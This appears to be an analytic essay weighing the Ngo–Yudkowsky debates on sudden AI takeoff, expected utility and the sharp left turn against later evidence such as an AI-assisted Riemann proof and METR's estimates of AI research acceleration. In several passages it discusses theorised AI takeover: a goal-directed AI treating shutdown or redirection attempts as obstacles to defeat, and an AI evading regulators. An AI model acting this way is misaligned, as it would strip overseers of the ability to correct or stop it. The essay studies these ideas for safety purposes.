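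One of Ngo's reasons was evolutionary. Natural selection has done very little to make human brains good at science and a great deal to make them good at gaining power over others. He inferred that it should be much easier to build an AI with Einstein's level of ability in science than one with the same level of ability in conquest. Yudkowsky broadly agreed, but said that people who don't know what the two tasks have in common will overestimate how far they can improve scientific ability alone. When Ngo asked what they have in common, Yudkowsky said he had not had much luck explaining it. He later pointed to von Neumann, who besides his work in mathematics and science had opinions about politics and helped to generalise the theory of utility. The example is weak because von Neumann had the same evolved drives as everyone else, so it doesn't show what a great scientist without them would be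 like.

Ngo also argued that an AI can reason about its effects on the world a little or a lot. He said that physics equations are barely distinguishable from mathematics, and that a file of results from the Large Hadron Collider is very different from the sights and sounds an agent receives while controlling a body. To him, good science seemed to require much less influence on the world than running a company. Yudkowsky conceded that an AI that studied only observations it had played no part in causing would be less dangerous than one that ran experiments, though he saw no pivotal act it could perform. For any more active AI, he thought the amount of influence mattered less than the abilities needed to exert it, just as making one mRNA vaccine in the sixteenth century would not have been much easier than making a hundred million.

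The vaccine comparison works because nearly all the difficulty is in making the first dose. Ngo claimed that reasoning about one's effects is different, and that training data may determine how much of it an AI has. The comparison therefore illustrates Yudkowsky's view but gives no reason to prefer it to Ngo's.

Ngo made a similar point about self-modelling. Almost every organism has it, but he thought an AI was unlikely to develop it without strong pressure from training. Yudkowsky distinguished between whether an AI scientist needs to model itself and whether it would be very close to doing so. If it were close, it might start modelling itself by accident as soon as this was even slightly useful. This is hard to test on today's chatbots because developers train them to describe themselves as AI systems.

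Finally, Ngo imagined an agent trained on experiments that last a few hours or days. It might be brilliant at extracting patterns from the data, yet after a week or a month it would forget what it was doing, because nobody had trained it to have a long-term memory. Yudkowsky regarded a limit on attention as a sensible precaution that would not make the problem safe, because information about the past can leak through whatever the system is still attending to. He also recalled that Transformer-XL, a language model, had learned with a window of about 380 tokens, or pieces of text, and then coped with about 4,000. Ngo was not surprised by that tenfold increase, and Yudkowsky would not have been surprised by a hundredfold one. An assistant that forgets its task after a week is also less useful than one that doesn't, so developers have good reason to train for longer tasks. Ngo may therefore be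 right about what short training produces and still get little safety from it.

In October, Ngo and Yudkowsky returned to the question of how scientists make discoveries. Ngo described two views. In the first, scientists pursue discoveries deliberately, choosing hypotheses and testing them. In the second, they rely on flashes of insight from a pattern-matcher that has little to do with the real-world consequences of its ideas. Yudkowsky said the first was true and the second false. He argued that insights come to people who were looking in the right places, and that if intuition led them there, past success and failure had trained it. Ngo thought this might hold only because evolution has optimised humans so little for science. He compared a more specialised mind to an athlete whose coach decides what to practise, but who performs almost entirely by trained intuition. If science can work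 this way, people could act as the coach for such a mind.

### The dispute over expected utility

Yudkowsky's confidence that strong problem-solvers will be consequentialists rests partly on expected utility theory. The theory gives each outcome a number *u* for how much the agent wants it, and a probability *p* that a given action leads to it. The value of the action is the sum of *p* × *u* over all its possible outcomes, and the agent takes the action with the highest value. Mathematicians have proved that, under certain assumptions, anyone who doesn't choose this way will sometimes make choices that work against each other. Suppose someone swaps five apples for an object, the object for two oranges, and the oranges for four apples. They have lost an apple and gained nothing. Yudkowsky argued that training removes such waste, and so pushes a system towards maximizing expected utility even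 if nobody writes down a utility function.

Soares compared a plan without this waste to a laser, in which all the light waves keep in step. A plan that can reach a distant goal has to correct for obstacles, as a laser beam would have to correct for fog and mirrors on the way to its target. People's attempts to shut the AI down or redirect it are also obstacles, so the corrections that make the plan work also tend to defeat those attempts. Yudkowsky called this a good analogy, and it explains why he thinks obedience is harder to train than competence.

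On 14 September, Ngo asked Yudkowsky which successful predictions people had made with expected utility theory. He reasoned that a deep theory should give insight in unexpected areas, and that people easily overrate a theory that fits what they already know. Yudkowsky answered that people want some things more than others, think some possibilities likelier than others, and act accordingly. For example, he said, if a regulation stops someone from making money in one way, they will look for another. He compared Ngo to a man who hears that evolutionary psychology predicts that people enjoy sex and dismisses this as common sense, forgetting that without evolution, creatures might just as well have wanted to roll down hills. He added that with only natural selection and humans to learn from, people who refuse to reason from known facts will end up relying on some other theory without admitting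 it.

In a written exchange after the debate, Yudkowsky said that Ngo was holding expected utility to the standard of Newton's gravity, which led astronomers to Neptune, when expected utility is more like probability theory or calculus. One asks whether the planets move as a particular calculation assumes, not whether calculus itself can discover a planet. Ngo replied that he first needed to know whether Yudkowsky's abstraction was well defined. He compared it to the financier George Soros's theory of reflexivity, whose supporters can also see examples of it everywhere. He wanted predictions mainly because they help distinguish a crisp idea from an evocative metaphor.

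Yudkowsky was right about calculus, but the comparison doesn't help him much. A theorem about coherent choices doesn't show whether training will produce a system that makes them. Everyday behaviour can't settle this either, because rival theories also predict it. Under prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, people also want things, expect things and look for ways round regulations, but they weigh losses and small probabilities in ways that are inconsistent with expected utility. Yudkowsky could fairly answer that an AI which wants things and plans for them is dangerous whichever formula describes it, but that makes the theory less important to his case than he suggested.

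Yudkowsky did offer Ngo one testable prediction. If developers train a large network until it solves many novel problems, he said, it will tend to value outcomes to different degrees, weigh the possible paths to them, and roughly multiply those values by those weights when its plans compete for resources.

### Mathematics, nanotechnology and the Riemann proof

Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed much less about mathematics. In his written case of 25 September, Ngo predicted that AIs would become superhuman at proving theorems while remaining far from general. Yudkowsky commented that he had no trouble with the idea of an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, before the world ended. In October, Ngo predicted that "math is like go", so shallow methods would be enough for it. Yudkowsky had the same sense, though he thought mathematics was perhaps not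 as shallow as Go.

Yudkowsky would not extend this to inventing nanotechnology. Besides the mental steps he had listed, such as finding new ways to represent a question, he expected the work to need abstract concepts that nobody has yet. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, has neither those concepts nor any machinery for inventing or using them. He asked why a system powerful enough to do all this would fail to notice that the world contains humans, or to notice itself. His example of a task at this level was to make two strawberries identical down to their cells and put them on a plate. He expected the first AI that could do this to be able to end the world too.

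Ngo suggested that the deep principles of engines had not been crucial to building early ones. Yudkowsky objected that steam engines did not work until people had the mathematics of heat. The history fits Ngo's claim better, since Thomas Newcomen had a steam engine pumping water in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published his theory of heat engines. But Newcomen could build an engine and see whether it ran, and Yudkowsky was talking about machines for which real tests are expensive.

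The Riemann hypothesis was proved on 20 November 2026. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge found the proof while working with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians announced the next day that it had passed several checkers. Claude is a large language model, as Yates (2026) notes in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, rather than a program built only to prove theorems. Alpöge did a good deal himself. According to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

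Both men had expected AI to prove great theorems, so the result alone favours neither of them. The kind of machine that produced it matters more. A prover that knew only formal mathematics would have been a clear example of the separation Ngo hoped for. Claude, which did much of the work, can also write software and discuss politics, and this fits Yudkowsky's view that the first machines to do such work will be able to do much else. However, Claude's breadth came from its developers training it on nearly everything, not from its mathematics. In terms of Yudkowsky's red cars, they had already shown it cars of every colour. Alpöge's role in the Riemann proof also looks very much like that of Ngo's coach.

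We can't tell from the proof how deeply Claude was thinking, either. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, says that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages before he gave up. That length could come from a vast number of shallow steps, but a formal proof spells out every small inference, and there may be a deep idea among them.

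The proof is little evidence about the pursuit of goals, because Alpöge chose the problem and guided the search. An accident would also be hard to interpret. Suppose someone told a model that it was working in a simulation but had mistakenly connected it to the real world, and it did real damage. The model would resemble Yudkowsky's hypothetical planner, since it would need no new desire to do harm. But people would still have given it the task, and carrying out a task recklessly is very different from having the large, lasting ambitions that Ngo means by agency. Developers also train models such as Claude to act, not just to reason, so even this case couldn't show that skill at science had brought the pursuit of goals with it. A fair test would need a model that matched Claude at science but had never been trained to carry out tasks, and companies have little reason to build one.

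## Whether general ability would appear suddenly

Yudkowsky's last premise is that AI will acquire the core over a short interval. At least three things could change abruptly when it does. The algorithm that training builds inside the network might switch from stored patterns to general reasoning. The system's performance on tests might rise sharply. Or its effect on the world might suddenly grow, for example if a company found that it could do without a whole department. These changes need not happen together. A network could acquire a better algorithm and hardly use it at first, and a slow gain in accuracy could transform an industry once customers trust the product. A discontinuous takeoff, in which AI goes from modest to world-changing in one jump, requires an abrupt change in AI's effect on the world, whether or not the algorithm changes abruptly.

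### From stored patterns to general reasoning

In a document that he and Yudkowsky annotated in September 2021, Ngo argued that memorising patterns and general intelligence lie on a continuous spectrum. He said that a system that has to memorise more and more patterns must start to understand them abstractly and infer some parts from others. If the patterns come from the real world, the system gradually builds a model of that world. His example of gradual progress was the range from less to more intelligent animals, excluding humans. He admitted that his view deserved less credit because he had been closer to Yudkowsky's position before the GPT models appeared.

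Yudkowsky agreed with this account of memorising, but said one could accept it and still doubt that networks like GPT would keep getting deeper until they generalised as well as people do. Earlier networks had struggled with patterns that transformers, the design behind GPT, could learn, and transformers might reach a limit too. In October he gave the example of early neural networks, which for a long time had only a few layers because the training signal faded or exploded in deeper ones. He recalled that Geoffrey Hinton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov found a way round this in about 2006.

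Ngo thought that neural networks had improved fairly continuously over many decades. Yudkowsky replied that a smooth graph drawn afterwards would not impress him unless somebody at the time had used it to predict the right abilities. OpenAI has since met part of this demand by extrapolating from much smaller models to forecast how accurately GPT-4 would predict text. However, it forecast only the average error, not which new abilities would come with it.

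Ruthenis (2023), in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, defends the much sharper view that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it. Ruthenis compares general intelligence to Turing completeness, the property that lets a set of rules carry out any computation. A system that falls just short of Turing completeness can't do this, however elaborate it is. Ruthenis thinks human thought is similarly universal, because people can model any system given enough time and paper.

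Ruthenis also distinguishes a jump in mechanism from a jump in visible ability. The general component might start with little computing power, and older habits might often override it, just as humans with modern-sized brains lived as hunter-gatherers for thousands of years before they built cities. In principle, this would give people time to experiment on a weak AGI. Ruthenis expects them to waste that time, because the system would still behave mostly like its predecessors, and the lessons they learned from it would stop applying once the general component took over.

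A commenter objected that Turing completeness is a very low bar that some extremely simple systems pass. If general intelligence is like that, neural networks may have crossed the threshold by 1995 and improved gradually since. Ruthenis answered that without a real threshold, we should expect some animals to do clever things that humans can't understand, but we always seem able to work out what they are doing. That is some evidence that humans are past a threshold, but it doesn't show that today's AIs are still short of one.

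Ruthenis compares the arrival of AGI to grokking, in which a small network that has memorised its training examples suddenly starts to answer new ones correctly. Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed such a network in 2023 and found that the general algorithm had developed gradually before the scores jumped. Their network only did a simple kind of addition, but the result shows that test scores can jump even when the network's internal workings change gradually.

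### Error rates and missing pieces

Shulman's comment about long chains of reasoning gives another way for smooth progress to look like a jump. If a task has *n* steps, the system gets each step wrong with probability *e*, and one mistake ruins the result, the chance of success is (1 − *e*)^*n*.

| Error per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 0.6% | almost 0% |
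| 1% | 90% | 37% | almost 0% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Judged only by the 100-step task, the system would seem to go from useless to reliable, even though its error rate fell steadily. The length of task that it completes half the time is roughly 0.69/*e*, so it doubles whenever the error rate halves. METR publishes a similar measure, the time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled person if a model succeeds at it half the time. According to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, this horizon has doubled about every three and a half months for models released in 2024 and 2025, twice the pace of METR's original estimate. If error rates halved that quickly, success on the 100-step task would rise from 0.6 to 53 per cent in less than a year. Real agents catch some of their mistakes, and METR's tasks are mostly about coding, so this is only a rough guide. In *Clarifying and predicting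 AGI* (2023), Ngo similarly defined generality partly by how long human experts would need to match a system on most intellectual tasks, which makes generality a matter of degree.

When Ngo and Yudkowsky talked in October 2021, Yudkowsky gave a broader reason to expect jumps. He said that complicated systems often contain thresholds, and that people imagine one smooth curve only because they don't know the details. Culture had been a threshold in human history, and he thought the lesson was to expect AI's history to have strange thresholds of its own. This reasoning is sensible, but it supports many thresholds better than one big one. If dozens of abilities switch on at different times, their average still rises smoothly, so a large jump requires something that makes them switch on together.

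Yudkowsky thought the ability to do science might appear suddenly, because science doesn't work until every piece is in place. A system with nine of the ten necessary skills might discover nothing, then discover a great deal when it gets the tenth. But a person can often supply the missing skill, as Alpöge did for Claude in the Riemann proof. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore stronger for AIs working alone than for AIs working with people.

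Ngo conceded that the nanotechnology example made him more sympathetic to the idea that general intelligence would bring a sharp discontinuity. It also made him expect AGI to arrive later, which would leave more time to do interesting things with narrow AI. Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, had expected a great deal from scaling up existing networks, and Ngo thought this counted more against Amodei's view than against Christiano's gradual picture.

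### The gap between the village idiot and Einstein

Ngo's argument about the village idiot and Einstein also counted against a jump, since it implied that narrow AI was unlikely to stall in the small gap between them. Yudkowsky expected narrow AI to stall below the village idiot. He granted that the gap was a little wider than he used to think, because Go programs had taken a couple of years to get from professional level to beating the world's best players.

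Yudkowsky said something later in the talk that would have made a better reply. Ngo had asked how much slower science would go if everyone's IQ fell by 30 points, and Yudkowsky thought it might never get much further than it has now. Ngo found it a strange coincidence that humans would be so close to the minimum intelligence needed. Yudkowsky replied that humanity is "exactly the species that finds it barely possible to do science", because if less intelligence were enough, people would have reached this point with less. Ngo thought this was truer of civilisation than of science, since people can improve a plough by tinkering but can't get to relativity that way.

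If Yudkowsky is right about this, people at the low end of the human range contribute almost nothing to original science, and Ngo accepted that for someone at the tenth percentile. An AI could then outperform them at research and still lack most of Einstein's ability. Although their brains are similar to Einstein's, the gap in discoveries is very wide, so an AI stalling between the two levels would be less surprising.

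Yudkowsky's actual answer has held up less well. Today's models are far better than a village idiot at almost any abstract question, and some help prove famous theorems. He could reply that these models have become general, so they are no longer the narrow AI he had in mind. But that would mean generality arrived over several generations of models, while millions of people were using them, and nobody can identify the week it appeared.

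### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares called the expected jump the "sharp left turn". He guessed that some team would eventually build an AI that generalises far enough beyond its training to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. He argued that its good behaviour would then fail to generalise along with its abilities. In his view, training pulls systems towards general competence because many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, but nothing comparable pulls their goals towards what their developers want. Yudkowsky made the same argument that year in *AGI Ruin*, where he said that contact with reality corrects a system's false beliefs but not its choice of goals.

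Soares did not mean recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design and so becomes better at improving it again. He pointed out that humans surpassed other animals without being able to redesign their brains. He cited measures such as airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity, all of which rose sharply once humans had machines. But human airspeed rose in the twentieth century, when brains were much like those of 100,000 years earlier, so his example shows an abrupt effect without any recent change in the underlying algorithm. The pull towards general competence is a reason to expect AIs to reach it, but not necessarily quickly.

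Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, tried to say more exactly what the threshold might be. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (Byrnes, 2025) argued that open-ended progress requires producing ideas, picking out the good ones, and building on them without limit. He thought Pope, who attributed the human jump to culture, had explained how people pass ideas on but neglected how they choose between them and build on the results. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper come out knowing more mathematics. An AI can do something similar in chess or formal proof, where a program can check its work, but humans also do it in law, business and philosophy, where no such program exists.

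In January 2025 Byrnes judged that no publicly available model had all three abilities to a significant degree. He expected the change to be "more gradual than literally a single run" of training, taking perhaps a couple of years, and feared that people would waste that time. His version is easier to test than an all-or-nothing core, because one can check whether a system keeps improving in a field where it has no external check on its answers. The Riemann proof is a poor test because a proof checker could confirm every step.

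### When people stop filling the gaps

Ngo's main argument about AI's effect on the world was that people will do whatever AIs can't, so the effect should have few thresholds. He thought culture had been a sharp threshold for humans partly because no other intelligent species was there to teach it to our ancestors. Yudkowsky said his own model contained something similar. He expected that, until AI could bypass the human economy altogether, businesses would combine mostly human work with one thing AI does, collect the profits and not attempt anything more ambitious.

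Ngo and Yudkowsky could both be right. If AI does a share *s* of some work almost instantly, while people do the rest as slowly as before, the work goes 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast. If AI does half, the speed doubles. At 90 per cent it is ten times the old speed, at 99 per cent a hundred times, and at 100 per cent people no longer limit it. Human help therefore makes the early gains gradual, but the largest gains come when AI takes over the last of the tasks people do. Materials, regulators and slow experiments could still slow the work then. Yudkowsky thought a superhuman AI could get round the regulators by building nanomachines without permission.

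On 14 September 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed which technologies would arrive before AGI. Yudkowsky said he expected GDP to stay on its previous trend until the world ended. He blamed regulation more than technology, since builders already know how to make cheap houses but often can't do so legally. Ngo agreed that regulation was a huge problem but did not think it severe enough to cause a fast takeoff.

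The forecast held up for at least the first few years. The US economy grew by a little under 3 per cent in both 2023 and 2024, an ordinary rate for a good year, even though millions of people were already using ChatGPT. Revenue at the AI companies has risen much faster. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, put growth at the leading companies at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised eightfold in early 2026. Some of that acceleration occurred because Anthropic was growing faster than OpenAI and made up an increasing share of the total.

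But ordinary economic growth is weak evidence for a sudden takeoff. It fits Yudkowsky's view that AI will have little effect on the economy until it no longer needs people, but slow adoption or models that are still unreliable at long tasks could also explain it.

Yudkowsky's other forecasts had mixed results. He told Ngo that he expected AGI to kill everyone before companies commercialised self-driving cars. On 14 November he called this incautious, and suggested replacing "expect" with "would very tentatively guess". The original forecast was wrong, since Waymo was providing hundreds of thousands of paid driverless rides a week by 2025. It was arguably out of date when he made it, because Waymo had opened a paid driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. He did better in saying that he would not be surprised by online anime companions with impressively humanlike conversation,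 which several companies now sell.

In October 2021, Yudkowsky was pretty sure that GPT-4 would not produce reasonable science papers that were actually correct, and he thought "largely 'nope'" for a GPT-5 that was simply bigger and trained for longer. GPT-4 did not produce them. GPT-5 is a poor test because OpenAI also trained it to reason at length before answering. Yudkowsky could not rule out that people would get correct papers out of shallow systems by any means within five years, a period that ended in October 2026, but he said it would surprise him. AI has since produced correct new mathematics, but he and Ngo had both thought mathematics easier than empirical science, and Yudkowsky would want to know whether the systems behind it are still shallow.

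Forecasts about how long AI will stay near human level are the most relevant to takeoff and the hardest to score. Yudkowsky said in November 2021 that he would be "very pleasantly surprised" by five years in which people had systems that could dramatically raise world GDP and actually used them for this. He also thought it would be quite weird to spend a long time with AGIs that could converse like humans and run their own companies but were not much good at science. People have had fluent chatbots since late 2022, and for most of that time the chatbots contributed little to research. But they weren't running companies, and economic growth in 2023 and 2024 was ordinary. On a strict reading, the five years had not begun by the end of 2024. If they began with GPT-4's release in March 2023, they end in March 2028.

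### AI that speeds up AI research

Yudkowsky's early writing stressed recursive self-improvement, but AI became powerful through larger networks and more computing power, with people doing the research. Ngo inferred that consequentialism, another of Yudkowsky's abstractions, might also prove less important in practice. He argued that if someone had told them in 2008 that a surprising revolution in AI was coming, they should have become less confident that recursive self-improvement would be what mattered, even without knowing what the revolution was.

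Yudkowsky answered that his argument about self-improvement was correct but addressed the wrong subject. He said he had always meant it to explain how an AGI would go far beyond humans, not how AI would reach human level. While answering Hanson, who expected slower progress, he had missed a more boring way for Hanson to be wrong, which was that using more hardware would work. He called this a case of the Law of Earlier Failure, his rule that plans and arguments usually fail at a boring point before they reach the interesting one.

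His account is fair, and it means that progress was faster than his opponents expected. Ngo is still right that a theory can be true but matter less than its author thinks, because other things happen first. In this case, AI became useful to millions of people before it did much to improve itself, which gave researchers years to study weaker systems.

There is now evidence that AI has begun to speed up its own development, with people still involved. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR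 would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. METR's estimate from Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index was 1.9, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8, but it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If so, Anthropic would be progressing at only about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR said much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. A separate assessment, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic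 that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

If the rate of progress doubles, ability grows faster but doesn't jump, and the change falls far short of the explosion that Yudkowsky described. But the arithmetic of filling gaps applies to AI research too, and Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Suppose that AI's share of the research rose smoothly from half to nine-tenths, and that nothing else slowed the work. Progress would go from twice the old rate to ten times it, and five years of advances at the old rate would take six months. This could happen without a new core appearing in any model. Even if Ngo is right that general ability comes gradually, people might have very little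 time to practise on each generation of AI before the next one arrives.
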